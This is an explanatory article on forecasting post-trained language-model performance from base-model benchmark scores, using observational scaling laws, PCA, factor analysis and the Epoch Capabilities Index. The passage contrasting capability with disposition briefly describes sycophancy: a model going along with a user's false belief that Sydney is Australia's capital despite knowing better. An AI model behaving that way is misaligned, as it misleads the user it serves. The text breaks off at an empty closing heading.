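# Predicting post-trained model behavior from base-model measurements: observational scaling methods

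## What does it mean to predict a post-trained model from its base model?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, and produces a base model. A base model has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may write a second request, as if both were posts on the same cooking forum.

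In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. They usually train it to imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and to favour the better of two responses (preference training), and they reward its successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning). The data, methods and settings of a post-training run are its recipe. Two developers can apply different recipes to the same base model and get very different post-trained models.

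Predicting a post-trained model from its base model means measuring the base model before post-training starts and using the results to estimate how well the post-trained model will do on some test. Researchers also forecast post-trained performance from other evidence, such as the amount of pretraining compute or the post-trained model's scores on easier tests. They often treat these forecasts as the same, though they need different data and can fail for different reasons.

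### Why developers want a forecast

Post-training usually takes less computation than pretraining, but developers have to repeat it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the costs for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) took about 47 days to pretrain and about nine days to post-train on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million in total at $2 per chip-hour. The team ran each post-training stage several times. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, because they could not use existing theory to pick the best settings for a given base model in advance. After the first release, they continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days.

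The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They put the increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3 at more than tenfold.

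A developer with several candidate base models would therefore like to know which one is worth this expense. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) defines the task as finding a score that can be computed from the base models alone and ranks them in the same order as their results after post-training. A correct ranking is enough to choose a base model, but it doesn't show whether the finished model will pass a particular threshold, which a safety team, for example, would need to know to have warning of a dangerous capability.

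### Scoring a base model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage of correct answers. For example, GSM8K contains school maths word problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and IFEval contains requests with checkable instructions about things like length or format.

Evaluators can ask an assistant these questions directly, but they need a workaround for a base model. The most common is the few-shot prompt, which places a few solved examples before the new question so that the model continues the pattern by answering. The choice of examples can affect the score, so a fair comparison needs the same prompts for every model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the predecessor of Olmo 3, used standardized prompts and examples for this reason.

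An evaluator can score a base model on multiple-choice questions without having it generate text. Suppose the question is which planet is the largest, with the options Mars, Jupiter and Venus. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, and marks the question correct if Jupiter's is highest. A finer measure uses the probability of the right answer. Ettinger and colleagues used the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes, to compare small models that scored no better than chance on the ordinary version of a test. Li and colleagues compared whole responses, counting how often a base model assigned a higher likelihood to a good response than to a flawed one.

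### Three forecasts

Predicting a post-trained model from its base model means using the base model's scores to forecast the scores it will get after post-training. For example, a company might have two new base models that score 40% and 60% on a few-shot maths test. Its earlier base models with similar scores reached about 70% and 85% after its usual post-training recipe, so it expects about 85% from the better model and post-trains only that one.

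A forecast across tasks uses a post-trained model's scores on simple benchmarks to predict its score on a harder task. It involves no base model. For example, a company might have an assistant's scores on a quiz and a coding test and want to know how often it could book a complete trip on live websites, which takes a week to test. If twenty other assistants have scores on all three, the company can use them to estimate the assistant's success rate at, say, 35%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) similarly fills in missing scores in an 84-by-133 table of public benchmark results. The method is unreliable for a model whose pattern of strengths is unlike that of any other model in the table.

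A forecast across scale uses training compute or the results of small models to predict the results of a larger one. For example, a laboratory might train models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters in the same way, see scores of 20%, 30% and 41%, and estimate from these what a model of 30 billion parameters would score. Some laboratories train such a series, called a model ladder, specifically to make these forecasts.

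In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which gave the observational method its name, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) report that they can predict the effect of "post-training interventions". The two interventions they tested are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning, and self-consistency, which takes a vote over several answers. Neither changes the model, so neither is post-training in the sense used here. Their predictions about agents start from the scores of models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so these are predictions across tasks, not from base models to post-trained ones.

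A forecast across tasks predicts one of the finished model's scores from another, so the post-training recipe has already affected both. In a forecast across post-training, the recipe comes after the measurement, and it can have a large effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues list 43.8% for their own 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and 38.8% for the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. After post-training, the scores are 96.2% and 51.5%. The base and post-trained tests come from separate suites, so the gains are not exact, but the gap grew from 5 points to about 45. Ettinger and colleagues had trained Olmo 3 to reason at length before it answers.

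Some studies combine two of the forecasts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicts the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed directly from pretraining compute. It also finds that base models score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but well below them on maths and instruction following.

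### Capability and disposition

Most of these forecasts concern capabilities, meaning what a model can do when someone prompts or trains it to try. A disposition, or propensity, is what a model tends to do when several responses are open to it. For example, a model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia has the capability to tell that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false. If a user writes that she will visit the parliament in Sydney because it is the capital, the model may correct her or go along with it. A tendency to go along is a disposition, usually called sycophancy. We can't predict from the quiz answer alone how the model will respond to this user, and a model that goes along out of ignorance has a different fault from one that goes along despite knowing better.

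*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) distinguishes capabilities from dispositions mathematically. It assumes that more of a capability never hurts, so the probability of success rises steadily with it. A model can have too much or too little of a disposition, so success is most likely within a band. In the paper's example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance is the best choice, but a model that is too cautious takes the $10 and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance.

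They pushed models towards one extreme or the other, estimated each model's disposition on one benchmark, and found that the estimate predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This is encouraging for forecasts across tasks, but it doesn't show whether forecasts work across post-training. That is probably harder, because much of the purpose of post-training is to change dispositions.

### Compute scaling laws

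Forecasts across scale rest on a regularity in pretraining. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run, and for the standard kind of language model they estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For Meta's Llama-2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs.

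Pretraining directly reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Within one model family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer pretrained by the same method, the loss falls with compute along a power law:

L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Here h is a floor that extra compute does not lower, and researchers fit c, γ and h to the models they have trained. If γ were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about a fifth. On logarithmic axes, this part of the loss forms a straight line that researchers can extend to larger models.

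Accuracy on a benchmark behaves differently because it has a bottom and a top. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) gives this as the reason for an S-shaped, or logistic, curve: a very weak model can only guess, a very strong one approaches the maximum, and the curve is flat at both ends. In its simplest form,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log C))

where β sets how steeply accuracy climbs and α at what compute the climb happens. If guessing already earns some points, or if faulty questions keep the maximum below 100%, the curve needs two more numbers.

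A single family rarely contains enough models to fit such a curve. Llama-2 came in three sizes, and Ruan and colleagues put the usual number for open families at three to five. The curve has four parameters to estimate (a floor, a ceiling, α and β), so three models are too few to determine it, and four are too few to also check the fit. Wide gaps between model sizes also make a steep but smooth climb look like a sudden jump.

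Extrapolation is harder when the small models all sit on the flat bottom of the curve, where a curve that is about to rise looks the same as one that will stay flat for a long time. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) studied Delphi, a series of open base models at twelve compute budgets. The largest, at 10^23 FLOPs, scored 25.9% on GSM8K, 12 points higher than predicted by an ordinary curve fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOPs. They then made the test easier for the small models by letting a stronger model that was given the solution influence each word of the answer. With these extra measurements, they could predict the largest model's score to within 3 points using only models of up to 10^20 FLOPs.

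Pooling model families would supply more points, but benchmark scores rise with compute at a different rate in each family, so a curve fitted to one does not fit another. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute on the horizontal axis with a few principal components, weighted sums of benchmark scores that they could calculate for any model. A curve fitted this way across existing models from many developers is called an observational scaling law.

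### Observation, experiment and held-out models

The models in such a pool are whatever developers chose to release, and they differ in many ways at once. Suppose that base models with high maths scores tend to become good assistants. Maths data in pretraining may be the cause, or well-funded developers may both buy better data and write better recipes. The difference hardly matters for a forecast as long as the next model comes from the same sort of developer, but it matters a great deal to a developer who adds maths data to raise the base score and expects a better assistant to follow. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models, make a related point about their own estimates: if the pool contains too few models from some better class of recipe, the score that developers could attain lies above the fitted curve.

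An experiment avoids the problem by changing one thing at a time. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them all in the same way, and ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The loss after pretraining was a good predictor of how many chess puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. They chose chess partly because such sweeps are too expensive for the largest language models. A smaller check with a 1-billion-parameter model and mathematical text was consistent with this result. Because the post-training recipe stayed fixed, the result does not cover developers who post-train differently.

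A high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, whatever the source of the data. A correlation coefficient measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line among models already measured. If those models range from tiny to huge, the huge ones will score highest on almost any two tests, and the coefficient will be close to 1. That coefficient may still not help a developer choose between two base models of the same size.

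A better check is to hold out some models, fit the curve to the rest, and report the error in predicting the held-out ones. Holding out models at random makes this easy, because they mostly fall between models already in the fit. Ruan and colleagues instead fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and tested them on 30 trained with more. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) held out training runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, and the average error stayed below 3 percentage points.

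Zhang and colleagues fit the boundary on models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, newer models exceeded the boundary more often, as one would expect if recipes for mathematical reasoning were improving while base-model compute stayed the same.

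## Why do a few numbers summarize a model's scores on many benchmarks?

The method of Ruan and colleagues can only work if a few weighted sums capture most of the information in a model's benchmark scores. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In most such tables the columns are correlated, because a model that does well on a science quiz usually does well on school maths too. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how much of the variation in the scores a few weighted sums can capture.

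### A worked example with invented scores

The scores in this table are invented, with 0.40 standing for 40%.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Code | PC-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.27 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The last column comes from the PCA. We first center each test's scores by subtracting their average. The averages are 0.55, 0.465 and 0.36, so model D's scores become 0.150, 0.165 and 0.160, and model A's become −0.150, −0.165 and −0.160.

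We then look for three weights, one per test, that turn a model's centered scores x into a single number:

PC-1 score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

PCA picks the weights that spread the models out the most, meaning that the squared PC-1 scores have the largest possible sum. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give a bigger spread. Here the weights are 0.55, 0.59 and 0.59, which are nearly equal. Model D's score is 0.55 × 0.150 + 0.59 × 0.165 + 0.59 × 0.160, or about 0.27.

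The squared centered scores in the whole table add up to 0.1669 and the squared PC-1 scores add up to 0.1666, so PC-1 accounts for 99.8% of the variance. We can also estimate the original scores from PC-1. For example, multiplying model D's PC-1 score by the code weight and adding the average code score gives 0.27 × 0.59 + 0.36 = 0.52, which is D's actual code score. Across all twelve scores, every estimate is off by less than one percentage point.

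Suppose we add a fifth model, E, that specializes in code and scores 0.45 on knowledge, 0.40 on maths and 0.60 on code. E falls between A and B on the first two tests but beats D on code, and no single number can represent that pattern. In a new PCA on all five models, PC-1 explains only 76% of the variance. PC-2, the direction at right angles to PC-1 that explains the most remaining variance, accounts for the other 24%. Its weights are −0.53, −0.41 and 0.75, so a model gets a high PC-2 score if it is better at code than its other results suggest. E scores 0.21 on PC-2, and the other four models score between −0.02 and −0.08.

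On PC-1, E scores 0.06 and C scores 0.08. The two models look about equally good on PC-1 alone, although E is 18 points better at code and C is 15 points better on knowledge.

In practice, analysts often divide each benchmark's scores by their spread, because a benchmark with scores from 5% to 95% would otherwise count for much more than one with scores from 60% to 70%. They also have to fill in missing scores, or drop the models or benchmarks with gaps, since PCA needs a complete table.

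### What researchers found in real tables

Ruan and colleagues built their main table from 77 base models in 21 families and eight benchmarks. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, the benchmarks cover common sense (ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande), programming (HumanEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and multilingual skills (XWinograd). Less than 1% of the scores were missing. PC-1 explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together about 97%.

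They interpreted PC-1 as general capability, because it is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. They called PC-2 reasoning, because it gives most weight to maths and code. PC-3 mainly reflects programming. These names are interpretations of the weights, which the choice of models helps explain. The pool included StarCoder and CodeLlama, which were trained specifically on code and correspond to model E. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave similar results.

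Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people for much longer. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists usually analyze this with factor analysis, a relative of PCA. Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden variables, called factors, produce the variation in scores that the tests share, and that the rest is specific to each test. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them.

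*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied this method to language models. In the first version, by Ilić alone, a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance on two public rankings, the Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE. The later version uses 12 tests and 591 models, left after removing near-copies from an initial 3,862. All the tests correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. But statistical models with one or two factors fitted poorly. The statistical model that fitted has a general factor that accounts for 66% of the variance, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and a few extra links between pairs of similar tests.

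Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached an apparently different answer. They analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, and found three factors that together explain 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension (33%), language modeling (31%) and reasoning (17%), where language modeling means predicting raw text. The fit was poor with only 29 models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better on small samples.

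Burnell and colleagues' 33% is compatible with the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found for PC-1. PCA puts as much variance as possible into the first component. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors until each one lined up with a group of tasks, which divides the variance more evenly, and they allowed the factors to correlate. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so a good part of what the tasks share could also appear as one general dimension. Language modeling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, and with so few models the true value could be zero.

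The language-modeling factor matters for predicting post-trained models. Eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned, and these tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modeling (−0.50). A single score for base and post-trained models together would hide this difference. The comparison is observational, but it is a reason to analyze base models separately, as Ruan and colleagues did.

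### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The tables in these studies are nearly complete, but many benchmark scores are missing for recent models. Developers stop running old benchmarks once every new model gets almost everything right, and nobody runs the newest benchmarks on most of the old models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put all of these models on one scale despite the missing scores.

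The index uses a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose model X took tests 1 and 2, and model Y took tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show how the two models compare, and therefore how hard test 1 is relative to test 3. With enough overlaps, we can place every model and every test on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores that fill about a fifth of the table of models by benchmarks.

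Their formula is a logistic curve in which C stands for the model's capability instead of compute, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for its slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning tasks on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%.

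The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. As of June 2026, the index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version also reports the uncertainty of each value. For example, OpenAI's o1 is at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so it is unclear from these values which model is more capable.

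An ECI value summarizes a model's scores much as a PC-1 score does, but the ECI formula allows only one dimension from the start, while PCA finds how many a table needs. A single index therefore doesn't show that one number is enough. Ho and colleagues ran a better test by comparing the scores the formula gives with the real ones. The average R², the share of the variation in the real scores that the formula accounts for, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The formula had been fitted to these same scores, so this was not a test on held-out results.

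On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability value implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than expected and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind optimizes its models more for tasks with images.

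### Reasoning and agent models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the same data with PCA. It included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. The first principal component (PC-1) explained about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The largest weights were similar, between 0.19 and 0.30, and belonged to tests as different as GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Aider Polyglot (code editing) and SimpleBench (trick questions that call for common sense).

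PC-2 was much smaller than PC-1. Even a table of random numbers has components, so the analysis compared each component with those from random tables of the same shape, and PC-2 was only slightly larger. It gives positive weight to The Agent Company, OSWorld and other benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or completes long tasks, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard maths. The five models with the highest PC-2 scores were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest, hence the name "Claudiness".

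The drop from 80% to about half could mean that newer models are less alike, but it could also come from the choice of benchmarks, since the eight used by Ruan and colleagues include no agent tasks or images. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which also covers recent models, applies factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, using results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. So one dimension can still dominate among recent models when the benchmarks are fairly conventional.

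*DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, found that how well a general score summarizes a model's results depends on the benchmarks. On language-understanding benchmarks, overall differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance in scores. In the study's other group of benchmarks, the largest part of the variance, 46.3%, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. Models in that group were typically about 6 points above or below the average overall, but a model's result on any one benchmark typically deviated by a further 12 points, so a general score would be a poor guide to a single result.

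One factor therefore still dominates most general benchmark tables, but the second dimension appears in agent tasks. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. It explains that a model can have a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 if it does better on maths than on everything else. Highly specialized models can also get a low general score despite being very capable in their own field.

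### What else could produce a large first component?

PCA only describes how scores vary across a group of models, and a large PC-1 can arise in several ordinary ways. A large PC-1 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has a general ability that makes it good at everything.

One reason is that language models differ in scale, much as children differ in age. Suppose we test children aged 4 to 14 on vocabulary and on the long jump. Older children do better on both, so a single component captures most of the variance, even though a larger vocabulary doesn't help a child jump. If we tested only ten-year-olds, most of the correlation would disappear. Among language models, Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of model size correlated with all three of their factors, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modeling. Ruan and colleagues found that,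 within each model family, PC-1 rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

Release dates have a similar effect, because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods behind them. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. For instance, the organization METR's time-horizon measurements, which estimate how long a task AI models can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

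PC-1's share also depends on which benchmarks are included. If we remove the code test from the invented table but keep all five models, the share rises from 76% to 99%, because the remaining tests don't show what is unusual about Model E. Ilić and Gignac took nine of their 12 tests from MMLU, and the three that measure specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. They acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated their general factor. The ECI has a related weakness. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty makes it count double without adding any questions.

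Testing in another language doesn't necessarily add a dimension. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on eight kinds of Danish task and found that one component explained 75% of the variance. This component was most closely related to a set of multiple-choice questions that included Danish citizenship tests. The same analysis on Scandinavian and English tasks also gave close to one factor.

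The models in the table matter just as much, as model E shows. If they are all general-purpose, there may be too little specialization for PCA to detect. Many fine-tuned copies of one base model make the same profile count many times, so Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating the abilities that tasks demand, attributes the conflicting results of Ilić, Burnell and colleagues, and Epoch AI to too little variety in the tests and the models.

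A large PC-1 could also reflect which abilities developers choose to improve. Epoch AI's post on Claudiness contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

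The post treats the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, though not conclusive. A good test would be to check whether a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained on still correlates with PC-1. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what the training data contains.

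The distinction affects what we can predict from a capability score, meaning a model's position on PC-1. In either case, the score can help predict results on a new task, and it can even correlate with results on safety benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues found that tests of truthfulness and social bias loaded on the same reasoning factor as school maths. But if the abilities are separate, a developer who changes the post-training recipe to improve only one of them will produce a model like E, and a forecast from PC-1 alone will miss most of the change.

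## How is an observational scaling law fitted and tested?

To forecast a result from a capability score, we need a curve that connects the two. Ruan and colleagues get theirs from three equations, which relate a model's capabilities respectively to its benchmark scores, its training compute, and its result on the target (the test they want to predict).

### The equations

Benchmark scores are a linear function of capabilities:

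Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

Here Bᵢ is a model's centered score on benchmark i, S is the model's capability vector (a short list of numbers), and γᵢ is a list of weights for that benchmark. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Ruan and colleagues use the model's positions on PC-1, PC-2 and PC-3 as S.

They calculate S directly from the scores. PCA gives directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, so the weights used to estimate the scores from S also give S from the scores, as they did for model D in the invented example. This calculation requires no information about training, so S is available even for models like GPT-4, whose developer doesn't disclose the compute.

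Ruan and colleagues center the scores but don't divide them by their spread, because most already lie between 0 and 1. They fill in each missing score with the benchmark's average. They then run PCA, replace the filled-in scores with the values predicted from PC-1, and repeat these two steps until the values converge.

Capabilities are a linear function of the logarithm of compute within each model family:

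S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

C is the training compute and f is the family. θ_f is the family's slope, meaning how much capability the family gains when compute grows by a given factor, and ν_f is its intercept. Both can differ a lot between families. For example, GPT-NeoX-20B and Qwen1.5-4B each took about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOPs to train, but they score 25% and 57% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%.

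The error on the target is a logistic function of capabilities:

error = h × logistic(β · S + α)

The weights β, the shift α and the scale h are the same for every family. The method therefore assumes that two models with the same S will do equally well on the target, no matter who built them or how much compute their training used.

The number h allows for guessing. If h is 0.8, the predicted error rate can't exceed 80%, so predicted accuracy can't fall below 20%. Ruan and colleagues restrict h to between 0.8 and 1, and in most of their fits it is 1. When h is 1, the equation simplifies to accuracy = logistic(β · S + α), with the signs of β and α reversed.

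### Fitting the invented models

Suppose the four invented models A to D also took a new, harder test. To keep the example simple, S is the PC-1 score alone.

| Model | S | Accuracy on the new test | log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.27 | 0.04 | −3.18 |
| B | −0.09 | 0.15 | −1.73 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.43 | −0.28 |
| D | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.21 |

The last column, called the logit, undoes the logistic curve, so we can fit a straight line to it. The logit rises by about 1.45 for each step of 0.18 in S, which is a slope of 8, and the line passes through −1 where S is 0. The fitted curve is

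accuracy = logistic(8S − 1)

If a stronger model has an S of 0.45, its forecast is logistic(2.6), or 93%. Real scores scatter around the curve, so Ruan and colleagues choose the β, α and h that minimize the squared errors.

This forecast requires the stronger model's scores on the knowledge, maths and code tests, so somebody has to train that model first. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, we would have to estimate its S from the planned compute, using its own family's slope and intercept, which we can't get from the shared curve.

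### Equivalent compute

The value of β · S + α, which we can call P, is hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues therefore convert it into units of compute. They take one reference family, Llama-2, and fit a straight line to its models:

P ≈ w × log C + b

Solving this equation for C gives any other model's Llama-2-equivalent compute, the amount of compute a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well on the target.

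Suppose w is 2 and b is −3 for a reference family, with base-10 logarithms and compute in units of 10^21 FLOPs. Model C has a P of −0.28, so the logarithm of its equivalent compute is 1.36, which is about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. Model D has a P of 1.19, which gives about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Either model may have used much more or much less compute than its estimate.

The conversion only relabels the horizontal axis, so it doesn't change any forecast. A model has a different equivalent compute for each target, because β depends on the target. The line for Llama-2 is fitted to only three models.

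### Smooth curves that look like jumps

Suppose a laboratory has only three models, with S at −0.45, −0.27 and 0.45. The fitted curve gives them accuracies of 1%, 4% and 93%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly in the largest model. If the laboratory adds models B, C and D, with fitted accuracies of 15%, 43% and 77%, accuracy rises smoothly with S.

Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly with scale "emergent". Ruan and colleagues tested four tasks with this label from BIG-Bench, a large set of language-model tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. On their fitted curve for subtraction, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as Llama-2-equivalent compute grows about sixfold. Llama-2 7B and 70B differ tenfold in compute, so a model family with gaps that large could go from below 10% to above 90%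 between one model and the next. For word unscrambling, the same rise takes about a 160-fold increase in compute.

For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to the 47 weaker models and tested it on the 30 stronger ones. On arithmetic, many of the 47 were already close to perfect, which would have made the forecast trivial. They therefore lowered the compute cutoff for the fit to a quarter of Llama-2 7B's compute and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks that determine S. They also fitted the PCA to the weaker models only, so the stronger ones could not influence how S was defined.

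The forecasts from benchmark scores were much more accurate than those from training compute or model size, and they often predicted where scores would climb using models that scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts from compute do badly here because they predict similar performance for GPT-NeoX-20B and Qwen1.5-4B. The benchmark forecasts were less accurate on transcribing words into phonetic symbols, a task Ruan and colleagues think their benchmarks may not cover well. The confidence intervals were wider on tasks where few of the weaker models scored above chance, such as the Persian questions.

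The choice of limit could have made the method look more accurate than it is, so they varied it so that the test set ranged from 60% to 5% of the models. In seven of eight comparisons on emergent tasks, S with three components had a much lower overall error than compute or model size. They also tried one to four components, and three gave the most reliable forecasts across tasks.

PC-1 alone was not enough to predict the target. It captures most of the variation in the benchmark scores, but the target may depend on another component. In the subtraction formula, the weight on PC-3 is 39.6 and the weight on PC-1 is only 6.0.

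### Chain-of-thought and self-consistency

Ruan and colleagues used the same method to forecast the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, the prompting and sampling techniques that they call post-training. Their chain-of-thought prompt contained eight worked examples, and self-consistency took a vote over five answers. They fitted a separate curve for each technique on GSM8K, leaving GSM8K out of S, and again used the models up to Llama-2 7B to predict the stronger ones.

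The formulas they published let us work out what accuracy to expect at a given Llama-2-equivalent compute:

| Method on GSM8K | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs (Llama-2 7B) | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs (Llama-2 70B) | 8.4 × 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples only | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| Chain-of-thought | 17% | 61% | 92% |
| Chain-of-thought and self-consistency | 18% | 66% | 95% |

The gain from chain-of-thought grows from about 10 points to more than 50 over this range, while self-consistency never adds more than about 5 points in the table. A developer who tested chain-of-thought only on a small model would greatly underestimate its value. Ruan and colleagues report that the curves predicted the stronger models well and that forecasts from compute or model size were less reliable. On one other target, the average over a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, compute did nearly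 as well as the curves. Its main failure there was the Phi family, which was trained on synthetic data and does far better than its compute suggests.

Every model in the pool gets the same prompts and sampling, but post-training recipes differ between developers. Ruan and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work, so we can't tell from their GSM8K results whether a base model's scores predict how a post-training recipe will change it.

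They also use the fitted weights to explain which models benefit from chain-of-thought. Combining β with the PCA weights gives a weight for each original benchmark. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought raises the weight on MMLU from 1.5 to 5.0 and lowers the weight on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 1.2 to −0.1. They conclude that models with more general knowledge and better coding gain more from chain-of-thought than models with better common sense.

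Explanations based on the fitted weights are less reliable than the forecasts. On BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought lowers the weight on MMLU from 1.4 to 0.8. When benchmark scores rise and fall together, many sets of weights fit almost equally well, and individual weights can be implausible. For example, in the subtraction formula, one extra percentage point on a multilingual pronoun test would raise a predicted accuracy of 50% to about 58%. Such a weight does little harm while all the scores move together, but it could make the forecast badly wrong for a model with an unusual mix of scores.

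### Predictions registered in advance

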